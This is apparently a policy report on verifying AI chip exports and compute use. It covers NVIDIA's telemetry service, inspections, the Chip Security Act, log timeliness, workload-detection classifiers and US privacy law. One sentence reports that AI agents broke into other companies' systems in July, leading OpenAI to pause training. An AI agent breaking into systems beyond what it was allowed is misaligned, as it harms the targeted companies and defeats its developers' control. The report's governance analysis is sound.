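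NVIDIA reportedly collects that information separately. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that neoclouds must give NVIDIA lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. NVIDIA declined to comment and has not published such a requirement. Tom's Hardware also reports that NVIDIA requires cloud providers to supply at least 51% of their computing to customers outside China. Neither measure relies on telemetry. A restricted company can stay off a customer list by renting through a front company.

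The service doesn't establish what a chip computes either, because attestation doesn't cover the program a customer runs.

### Visits after delivery

Huang's Senate testimony gave a good reason for NVIDIA to keep checking customer sites after delivery. He said that NVIDIA's chips usually arrive at data centers inside computers, which often stay in their boxes for weeks or months. A boxed server can't run the software agent that sends reports or respond to a landmark's challenge, so someone has to count these servers in person.

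Customers can obstruct a count, though. Huang told the senators that NVIDIA had tried to check shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company under investigation for possible smuggling. He said NVIDIA stopped selling to the company after coming to suspect that it "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang had said some weeks before the hearing that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's deployed GPUs. The two statements need not conflict, because a count of deployed GPUs would not include any still in boxes.

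An inspector who looks in every box can also be fooled. US prosecutors alleged in March 2026 that smugglers had used replica servers to deceive inspectors, Exame reports. The scheme allegedly involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which some $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Attestation would help because an inspector could connect to each server and have its GPUs sign a fresh random number, which an empty case could not do.

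The Commerce Department also does end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the exported goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as declared. NVIDIA's visits check many of the same things, but while NVIDIA can refuse to supply a customer that turns its staff away, the department can put a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it from any US supplier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November.

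NVIDIA knows its hardware and sales records better than any official does, but it earns its money from the customers it inspects. The Commerce Department has no such conflict of interest, but it has limited capacity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes the responsible bureau as held back by a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and recommends on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports. Video inspections would cost less, but a dishonest operator could stage them or generate the video with AI.

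Avellar proposes running delay checks routinely and following up any anomaly with a video inspection or a visit. Independent auditors could do some of the work, although no system for accrediting them exists yet. Using Fleet Intelligence to decide where to inspect seems better than treating it as proof of location. A small inspectorate could start with the chips that go silent or answer too slowly.

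### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require exporters to have location verification on covered chips before export, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate", as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to report violations, including disabled tracking, so an agent that stopped sending data would concern the government as well as NVIDIA.

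The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. The Trump administration had not endorsed it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Congress was still negotiating the final defense bill, and lawmakers from both parties hoped to act before the end of the year.

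Supporters argue that the technology is ready. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backs the act, says the act doesn't prescribe one technology and would allow periodic on-site audits for offline sites. It also objects that trade associations want proof that location checks work at global scale before the law requires them, when nobody can get that proof without deploying them. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. According to Infobae, CSET concluded in September 2026 that a signal from the chip was the cheapest option the act allows.

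Trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in 2025. Transformer also describes an industry worry that foreign buyers would distrust tracked American chips and turn to competitors such as Huawei. NVIDIA now wants to impose location checks on some of its own customers, which weakens the claim that such checks are unworkable but doesn't show that they work across the whole market.

### The dispute over backdoors

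China's main cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. NVIDIA denies this, and wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (a kill switch disables a chip remotely). The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Some outside experts were also skeptical of the accusation, including Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, who pointed to the lack of detail in the regulator's announcement, as quoted in Schneier's blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

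Delay checks don't require a backdoor or a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a number, without sending the landmark server any information about the data it is processing. The accusation that a tool contains a backdoor or kill switch is easier to test with Fleet Intelligence, because anyone can read the agent's code and an operator can remove the agent.

But the regulator's concern has some basis. An enrolled operator sends an American company a minute-by-minute record of how hard its chips are working, and a US court or agency might be able to demand that record. The agent is open source, but this doesn't allow a Chinese engineer to inspect the GPU firmware that produces the signed evidence, so an operator that distrusts NVIDIA would have to accept the firmware unchecked.

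The Chip Security Act would help the United States find a diverted chip but not disable it. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, the congressman who co-sponsors the act, has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a license to operate and have to verify it before connecting. A chip that needed American permission to connect would be much closer to what the Chinese regulator says it fears.

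## How soon logs must arrive to catch a large training run

Fleet Intelligence sends readings every minute, while a log stored on a chip may sit for months before an inspector collects it. How much this difference matters depends on how long a training run lasts, how long the verifier needs to interpret the log, and what the verifier hopes to do with the result.

### Where the time goes

How soon logs can reveal a training run depends first on how often chips record snapshots. In Shavit's example, each chip saves one about every ten days, so an inspector who reads a single chip two days into a run has only an 18% chance of finding a snapshot from that run. Reading 20 of the chips used in the run raises the chance to 98%. If all 100,000 chips in the example cluster uploaded their snapshot hashes, the verifier would probably receive one within seconds of the run's start.

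The log then has to reach the verifier, either by upload or at the next visit.

The verifier next checks the log against the operator's training transcript. Nobody knows how long this analysis would take, because nobody has built such a system. Rerunning segments of the training need not be the slowest part, because a trusted cluster with 1% as many chips as the operator's could keep pace with the operator while repeating 1% of its work, provided the repeated segments fit on the smaller number of chips. Engineers looking for a concealed workload might need much longer than the reruns take. Seven days for the whole analysis is a guess, chosen for convenience.

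Finally, someone has to decide that the evidence amounts to a violation. A national regulator might do this in a day, but an international body whose members disagree could take weeks.

### What the verifier wants to do

A verifier that wants to stop a run must act before the run ends or exceeds the size the rule allows. If a rule bans runs above a certain number of operations, a snapshot taken before a run reaches that number doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could still have stopped in time. Shavit's sampling figures therefore apply only to catching runs of at least twice the limit. He suggests that the verifier catch runs before they break the rule by looking for runs at a fraction of the limit and sampling chips on a rolling basis.

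To act before anyone uses or copies the model, the verifier may need the logs no later than the end of training. Shavit notes that people could copy finished weights undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in under half an hour. The operator can also copy a half-trained model. If the operator spends a month testing before release, the verifier has another month to block the release, but it can prevent copying only if the weights can't leave the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests securing data centers against such copying and then monitoring them closely.

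Logs can arrive much later if the aim is only to prove a violation after the run. Shavit aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, but a chip could easily store several years of hashes, so a yearly visit could still produce proof. The operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then faces more inspections; Shavit puts the increase in the operator's chance of evasion at under 5%. Late proof is enough for a regulator that can impose a heavy fine, but it is less useful to a state whose rival already has the model.

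### How quickly a cluster reaches a threshold

Laws and proposals on AI training often set thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The example cluster reaches 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in about 29.

The largest data centers are now much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1,475,000 H100s, and that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has that of 1,019,000. The example cluster is closer in size to a Chinese site that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% use, with an H100 again taken as 10^15 operations a second, the times would be:

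| Cluster | Operations a day | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to repeat Grok 3's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 days | 36 days | 125 days |
| Example cluster | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 101 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7 hours | 2.8 days | 10 days |
| Colossus 2 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 5 hours | 2 days | 7 days |

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.5 × 10^26 operations. In normal use, a training run at the real sites would probably take longer than the times given, because a data center can run many jobs at once (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). But an operator in a hurry could use the whole site for one run.

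The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the shortest possible time to reach a fixed compute threshold has halved about as often.

Companies have mostly used larger clusters to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. Epoch AI's table lists training times of 95 days for GPT-4, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3, and has no run of that size after Grok 3. Epoch AI also finds that frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and estimates that runs beyond about nine months aren't worthwhile because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. A verifier may therefore have three months or more to catch an attempt at the most capable model, but only days to catch a run that barely exceeds a fixed threshold on a very large cluster.

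### The chance that a visit comes in time

Suppose that inspectors visit every R days, that a forbidden run lasts L days, and that analysis takes A days, including the decision. The finding is ready before the run ends only if a visit falls in the first L − A days of the run. If the run starts at a random point between visits, the wait for the next visit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to R days. The chance that the wait is short enough is

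P = min(1, (L − A) / R).

The formula holds when the analysis time A is less than the run length L. If analysis takes longer than the run, the chance is zero. The formula also assumes that at every visit, inspectors read at least one chip that took part in the run and has a record of it.

For a 29-day run and a seven-day analysis, inspectors have to arrive in the first 22 days. Monthly visits give 22/30, or about 73%. The same calculation for other runs, again with seven days of analysis, gives:

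| Run | Monthly visits | Quarterly visits | Yearly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (10^26 operations on Colossus 2) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 days (10^26 on the example cluster) | 73% | 24% | 6% |
| 90 days (the length of Grok 3's training) | 100% | 91% | 23% |

Continuous upload removes nearly all of the wait for a visit, but it does not shorten the analysis, so the verifier would reach its finding seven days into a run. By then, the 29-day run would be about a quarter complete (7/29), and the two-day run on Colossus 2 would have been over for five days. A longer run on Colossus 2 would have used about as much computation by the seventh day as went into all of Grok 3.

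Upload therefore has the greatest advantage over visits for runs of a few weeks. In a 90-day run, monthly visits would produce a finding on day 22 on average and day 37 at the latest, while upload would produce one on day 7. Both leave time to stop the run, although the operator would have a more useful partly trained model on day 37 than on day 7.

Faster analysis helps with either method. With monthly retrieval, cutting analysis from seven days to one would raise the chance of catching the 29-day run in time from 73% to 93%. If analysis still took seven days and an international body needed another week to reach a decision, that chance would fall to 50%. Even with continuous upload, the run would be almost half complete by the time of the decision.

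### Surprise visits, triggers and declarations

An operator that knows the inspection schedule can start its run the day after a visit rather than at a random time. If the next visit is 30 days away, a 29-day run finishes before the inspectors return, and the 73% chance of catching it in time falls to zero. To be sure of catching such a run, inspectors on a known schedule would have to come at least every 22 days.

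Unannounced visits help only if one visit doesn't give away when the next will be. Suppose inspectors come on one random day in each calendar month. An operator that receives them on the 1st knows that it has about four weeks to itself. A better method is to give every day the same chance of a visit, regardless of when the last one was. With an average of one visit every R days, the chance of a timely finding becomes

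P = 1 − e^(−(L − A)/R),

which is about 52% for the 29-day run and monthly visits. This is lower than 73% because random visits sometimes bunch together, but the operator can't reduce it by choosing when to start.

The verifier could also send inspectors when something looks wrong. If they arrived within three days of the start of the run, a seven-day analysis would be ready on day 10, when the 29-day run was about a third complete. Simple utilization readings could trigger these visits, while the more sensitive hashes stayed on site until someone collected them. But clusters are often busy for legitimate reasons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that classifying workloads from measurements such as power consumption would likely be difficult when a state is trying to disguise them. Classification might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access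 to the code, which would provide correctly labeled examples for comparison.

Declaring a run before it starts would probably help most. The verifier could examine the plan in advance and would then only have to check that the logged weights fit it. Weights that fit no declared run would already be grounds for an investigation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related method called compute accounting. The data center's operator keeps a register of what the chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. The example cluster has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million. If the operator can account for 90% of its chip-hours, the remaining 10% is enough for 10^25 operations in a month, or 10^26 in a little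 under ten months. A monthly check could therefore rule out a run of 10^26 operations within that month, but not one of 10^25. The checks would also have to cover other sites, because an operator could spread a run over several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

### When a run begins and ends

All these calculations assume that a run has a clear beginning and end. Developers now usually train a model in stages. After pre-training on a large body of data, they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which looks much like answering customers' questions from outside. A developer can also pause for weeks and then resume from saved weights.

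An operator could exploit this by dividing a run of 10^26 operations into ten stages of 10^25. Each stage would take less than three days on the example cluster, so a seven-day analysis would finish only after the stage had ended. If the verifier treated the ten stages as one run, the finding from the first stage would arrive well before the last stage. The verifier would first have to establish that each stage started from the weights the previous one produced. Training transcripts should show this, but only if the operator must also explain where its starting weights came from.

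European law already counts the stages together. Under the guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and later development by the same provider belongs to the same model. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computing, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Another company could therefore add about 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 10^26 without becoming the provider of a new model.

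### Legal deadlines

The AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations, or after the provider knows that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page.

If the two weeks began only when the run passed the threshold, the example cluster could have performed nearly 6 × 10^25 operations by the deadline, and Colossus 2 more than 7 × 10^26. In most cases the two weeks should start earlier. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the guidelines extend the duty to notify to the planning phase because developers allocate computing for large models in advance. A company that reserves a cluster in January for training in March could have to notify the Commission before the chips have any usage to log. But the Commission would be relying on what the company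 told it. Logs would mainly help to find companies that did not notify it, and they could arrive much later for that purpose.

The US Commerce Department proposed a slower system in September 2024, described in Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Developers would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, including their plans for the next six months. The example cluster, with a peak of exactly 10^20 operations a second, would have qualified if its network was fast enough. It could have completed a 29-day run between two reports, so the six-month forecast would have mattered more than the account of the past quarter.

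In some cases, companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this each quarter. A log collected a year later could then have shown that a confirmation was false.

The proposal rested mainly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's AI policy database, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since.

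### What an agreement to pause would need

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but did not call for an immediate pause. They said competitive pressure makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone (quoted by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). In September, a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to agree on a framework for pacing that third parties could verify.

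A company or state that stops training wants to know quickly if a competitor hasn't. OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some pauses may last only a few weeks and could begin and end between two quarterly inspections.

A complete ban on large training runs would simplify the analysis, because the verifier would no longer need to know what data a run used. The verifier would still have to distinguish training from permitted work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, would halt dangerous advances while keeping existing AI applications available.

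The deadline for detecting a violation depends on how much a cheating party could accomplish before the others responded. Timeliness goals in nuclear safeguards are based on similar reasoning. If the parties could tolerate 10^25 secret operations, they would have about three days to detect and stop a run on the example cluster and five hours on Colossus 2. A seven-day analysis would miss both deadlines even if every log arrived immediately.

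The available time would also shrink during a long pause if research on algorithms continued. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by what AI systems can do rather than by how much computing went into them. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a forbidden model that takes the example cluster 29 days to train would take about ten days a year later. The chance of a timely finding from monthly visits would fall from 73% to about 9%. With upload, the run would be nearly three-quarters complete when the analysis was ready.

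For a strict pause, it therefore seems better to make large runs physically slow than to rely on reading logs quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers one way to do this especially promising. Inspectors would let small groups of chips, perhaps 128 each, keep their fast internal links but would restrict each group's connection to everything else. That connection could carry a model's text answers but not the much larger exchanges that training across groups requires. A single group of H100s would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations, so even collecting its usage logs once a year would be soon enough. The verifier would still need to know within hours or days if someone had reconnected the groups, but cameras or a simple alarm could report that without a week of analysis.

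## How much data a large cluster would send and what it would reveal

A network link could easily carry every kind of usage log from a large cluster except copies of chip memory. For the other logs, the operator has more reason to worry about what they disclose than about the cost of sending them.

### The load from 100,000 chips

Suppose each chip in the example cluster reports fifty readings every minute, the default interval of NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. Allow 16 bytes for each reading, enough for a value, a time and a label. The number of readings and their size are assumptions. The cluster then sends

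100,000 × 50 × 16 bytes = 80 megabytes a minute,

or about 115 gigabytes a day. If the chips report every second instead, the total is 60 times larger.

Hashes take up far less space than copies of a chip's memory. If each chip in a 100,000-chip cluster records one 32-byte hash every ten days, as in Shavit's example, about 10,000 chips record one on any given day. Those hashes total 320 kilobytes, plus about a megabyte for signatures and serial numbers. Copying the whole memory of those 10,000 chips, at 80 gigabytes each for an H100, would produce 800 terabytes.

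| Record | Per day | Average rate | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash per chip every ten days | 320 kB | 30 bit/s | 9.6 MB |
| Fifty readings per chip each minute | 115 GB | 11 Mbit/s | 3.5 TB |
| Fifty readings per chip each second | 6.9 TB | 640 Mbit/s | 207 TB |
| One memory snapshot per chip every ten days | 800 TB | 74 Gbit/s | 24,000 TB |

A 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry the one-second readings with over 90% of its capacity to spare. The snapshots would need more than seven such links running all day. A large data center could probably buy that much capacity, but the verifier would also have to store 24,000 terabytes a month. On-site retrieval doesn't solve this, because an inspector visiting monthly would need about 800 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Data volume therefore rules out little besides the routine collection of full snapshots. Even for a cluster the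 size of Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100s, the one-second readings would come to 9.4 gigabits a second, which one link could still carry.

A fast outgoing link is also a security risk. An intruder who took over a link built for snapshots could steal two terabytes of model weights in under four minutes. The theft would take about 17 days if hardware limited the link to 11 megabits a second, and 17,000 years if the limit were 320 kilobytes a day.

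### Compression, summaries and samples

Counters should compress well because they often change little from one second to the next. A power reading to the nearest watt fits in two bytes. If the chips sent two-byte values in a fixed order and left out the repeated labels and times, one-second readings would take up about 0.9 terabytes a day instead of 6.9. Hashes and signatures look like random numbers, so they don't compress. Memory snapshots might shrink a good deal because chips in a training run often hold copies of the same weights, but the chips also hold intermediate results that differ from one to another.

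Summaries reduce the volume of data more, but they permanently lose detail. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses public power records from TX-Gaia, an MIT cluster with 448 GPUs. The records contain ten readings a second for each GPU in use, and the study averages them over a minute, so one number replaces 600. The averages still show changes within running jobs, which accounted for 69% of the variance in the cluster's five-minute power changes. Changes in the number of GPUs in use explained the other 31%. But a one-minute average hides any pattern that repeats every second, as the steps of a large training run often do.

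Sampling keeps the fine detail for only part of the time or some of the chips. If each chip sent 30 seconds of one-second readings every hour, the example cluster would produce 58 gigabytes a day, half as much as with one reading a minute. The verifier could instead collect full readings from 1% of the chips, choosing a new set each day. A run on 1,000 chips would then include about ten of the monitored chips on an average day. The operator must not be able to predict either sample, for the same reason that Shavit's snapshots come at random moments.

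The full set of memory snapshots is too large to send, so the operator keeps them, as in Shavit's scheme, and the verifier asks for a sample of perhaps 100 a month. Each month's sample takes up 8 terabytes, which fits on one drive.

### Recognizing training from a chip's counters

The best test so far of what counters can show is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They read nine counters once a second: the chip's utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host machine. Reading them didn't measurably slow the chip.

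Rahman and Tajdari collected 445,310 sets of readings from 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (using a finished model) and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier to decide from 30 seconds of readings whether a chip was training a model, and it was right 98.2% of the time.

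The 98.2% covers the whole collection, including 421 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised. On undisguised workloads, a classifier averaged 97.6% when tested on a kind of work it had not seen. The classifier did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises, and no classifier can help if the operator sends false readings.

The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the readings from chips that weren't training. If the whole example cluster were answering customers' questions, about 3,000 chips might appear to be training at any moment. A verifier interested in large runs could ignore scattered flags and look for thousands of chips flagged together for days. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs in one server, so nobody knows how the error rate would change in a cluster of 100,000. They expect large runs to be distinctive because the chips exchange so much data.

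Accuracy was nearly the same with five seconds of readings as with 30, which supports collecting short samples. But Rahman and Tajdari didn't test readings less frequent than one a second, so it is unknown whether a classifier could recognize training from Fleet Intelligence's default readings.

### Measurements that don't rely on the operator's software

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a separate instrument that an auditor could own, because an operator's software normally reads the counters. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using these recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy.

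If each sample took two bytes, such probes on every chip in the example cluster would produce 16 terabits a second, over 200 times as much as the memory snapshots. Gargiulo and Kulp found that accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many samples. At that rate, one five-second recording per chip per day would come to only 38 gigabytes for the whole cluster. The probes would be harder to arrange than the network link. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the probes to require physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the authority.

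A verifier could instead give the chip some work and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a chip puzzles that contain fresh random numbers. In one version, the chip has to multiply large matrices, the main arithmetic in AI, and return a result that the verifier can check with little computation. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. Another test times the chip as it hashes a block of data to judge whether the data are in the chip's own memory. The messages are tiny, but the puzzles use electricity and computing time that the operator could use for its own work. Monfared and colleagues call the results heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. The tests also need a live exchange with the chip, so an inspector couldn't apply them to a stored log.

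The smallest useful record may be the power draw of the whole site. In large training runs, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls together. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated power readings. With two readings a second, their method detected nearly all undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings that contained no training run. With one reading a second, it detected only a third, and with one every two seconds, it did no better than chance. At 16 bytes a reading, two readings a second add up to 2.8 megabytes a day for the entire site.

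Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-GPU site. Other periodic work can produce a similar rhythm, and a site meter doesn't show which chips are taking part. One reading a second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari because they had nine different counters from each chip.

A verifier may not need examples of forbidden work to detect it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a GPU during permitted work and flagged any later recording that looked different. This caught at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained prohibited training. But if training takes place while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor can later miss training.

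### What the readings disclose about the operator

A competitor could learn a lot from Rahman and Tajdari's counters, which they describe as privacy-preserving because the counters don't expose the model's weights, data or settings. If 90,000 chips in the example cluster became busy together on 1 March and went idle together on 29 May, anyone with the minute readings could infer a training run of about 2.8 × 10^26 operations, somewhat less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, and could expect a new model to follow.

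Readings from the other 10,000 chips would show how much spare capacity the operator had, which would help a customer negotiate a price. A sudden drop across the cluster would show an outage, and the length of the drop would show how quickly the operator recovered. A hostile state could use this to check whether an attack on the power supply had worked. The public records from TX-Gaia already allow this kind of inference on a small scale, since they show two distinct levels of use during 2021.

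It would be hard to remove this information without also removing what the verifier needs. Readings good enough to show that a large run is under way also show when it started and how many chips it uses.

More detailed measurements could reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used signals of this kind to recover neural networks' design and weights, and even text that users had entered. The raw recordings from a fast probe should therefore probably stay on site.

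An inspector who walks through the data center can see which chips the operator has, how it has connected and cooled them, and who works there, none of which appears in a log of power readings. If the inspector also copies the log, the verifier gets the same history that uploads would have provided, only later. The delay makes the log less sensitive, since last month's spare capacity matters much less to a competitor than today's. The operator can also see exactly what the inspector takes away, and under some proposals the log would be analyzed on site and never leave.

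### Theft and court orders

A year of per-minute readings from the example cluster takes up about 42 terabytes and would fit on two large hard drives. A thief who broke into a central store could copy the records of every operator that reported to it. If the logs stayed with the operators, the thief would have to break into each site separately. Encryption protects the records in transit and in storage, but the verifier has to decrypt them to use them, so anyone who controlled the verifier's computers could probably read them.

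Central storage would also make the readings easier to obtain by court order, because one order to a vendor holding readings from hundreds of operators could reach all of them. An operator can contest an order addressed to itself, but might not learn in time about one addressed to the vendor. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, reviews cloud companies' promises to customers about such demands. Amazon says it discloses customers' content only when the law or a binding government order requires it, and Microsoft responds to requests made through a valid legal process, such as a subpoena.

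### US law on searches and compute records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, it generally doesn't protect information people voluntarily give to others. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the phone numbers a person had dialed, because the phone company recorded them in the normal course of business. Lu expects courts to give the same treatment to cloud companies' usage logs and records of how much computing a customer bought.

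Lu argues that customers who encrypt their files can reasonably expect the contents to stay private even on someone else's computers, though she notes that courts haven't settled the question for cloud storage. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat mobile phone location records as voluntarily shared, since people need phones to take part in modern life.

Detailed telemetry may be harder to classify than Lu's argument suggests. Courts have denied protection to internet addresses partly because an address carries no substantive information. A monthly total of chip-hours similarly reveals little of substance. But one-second readings begin to resemble content if someone can work out from them that a customer is training a model. No court appears to have ruled on how to classify such readings.

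The Fourth Amendment risk also depends on what the law requires the cloud company to do. Lu cites *United States v. Miller*, a case about images of child abuse, in which a federal appeals court found that Google was not acting for the government. The law required Google to report such images once it knew of them, but not to search for them. By the same reasoning, requiring a company to hand over readings it already keeps is legally safer than requiring it to examine customers' data. If a company searched that data only because the government required it to, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search.

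An automatic flag might not give officials the right to look further either. Two of the country's regional appeals courts ruled that officials went beyond a company's private search when they opened files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others accepted similar searches. The same dispute could arise if a classifier flagged a customer's training run and officials then opened the training data without a warrant.

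Companies could also object under the First Amendment, which restricts laws that force people to speak. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose commercial information if it is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu thinks a duty to report when a training run took place and how much computing it used would pass this test. A duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes might not, because that judgment is partly opinion. She thinks a law requiring companies to write tools for decrypting their customers' data would probably be unconstitutional.

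If Lu is right, US law would permit most of the usage logs in the table above, apart from the memory snapshots. Her analysis concerns American cloud companies and their customers. The Fourth Amendment would probably do little to protect a foreign company using NVIDIA's chips abroad if a US agency sought the company's readings from NVIDIA.

### The Naperville smart-meter case

One federal appeals court has ruled on a rather similar kind of record. Naperville, a city in Illinois, runs its own electricity utility and installed smart meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. A residents' group sued. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one, because the city had significant interests in the program and the residents' privacy interests were limited.

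The digital rights group EFF welcomed the first part of the ruling, stressing the court's recognition that the readings reveal details of home life that the government could otherwise get only through a physical search. But the court limited the second part, cautioning that the outcome depended on several factors, including the 15-minute interval, according to Smart Cities Dive.

A regulator that collected telemetry from AI chips every minute would take readings 15 times as often as Naperville did, and one that collected it every second would take them 900 times as often. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a court would accept such a system. But US courts protect homes more strongly than business premises, so a data-center operator would probably have a weaker case than Naperville's residents did. The rulings on electronic recorders in trucks, which also concern a regulated business,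 may be a closer guide.

The city owned the utility, so the government was collecting the data itself, as a regulator would if it received uploads directly. If the uploads went to a private vendor such as NVIDIA instead, the third-party doctrine might make it easier for the government to get the readings from the vendor than to collect them itself.

### Coarser intervals

An operator that wants to disclose less could send averages over longer periods. Hourly averages would cut the data the example cluster sends from 115 gigabytes a day to about 2. They might also satisfy a court that considered the interval between readings, as the one in Naperville did.

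However, coarser readings would remove what the verifier most needs long before they hid what the operator most wants to protect. The rhythm that distinguishes training in a site's power draw lasts about a second, so coarser readings would not show it. They would still show the operator's spare capacity and, because a training run lasts weeks or months, when the run started and ended to within an hour.

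To obscure the timing of a 90-day run, the operator would have to report something like monthly totals. These would still be useful if the cluster was lightly used. At an average utilization of 5%, the example cluster would perform only about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a month, so the verifier could rule out a larger run. At 40%, the total would be 10^26, and the verifier couldn't tell from that total whether the chips had been training a model or serving customers.

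### Delayed release

The operator could instead keep the detailed readings and release them after a fixed period, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. To stop the operator from rewriting them in the meantime, each chip would send a signed hash of its log every day. The hashes for the whole cluster would total 3.2 megabytes a day, not counting the signatures. Each chip should mix a secret random number into its log before hashing it, so that nobody can guess simple readings from the hash.

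The delay postpones the verifier's findings by the same amount. With a 14-day delay and a seven-day analysis, the verifier would have a finding on day 21 of a 29-day run, when the run was 72% complete. With a 30-day delay, the finding would come eight days after the run ended. A 90-day delay would leave time to stop only the longest runs.

### Reports only when a threshold is crossed

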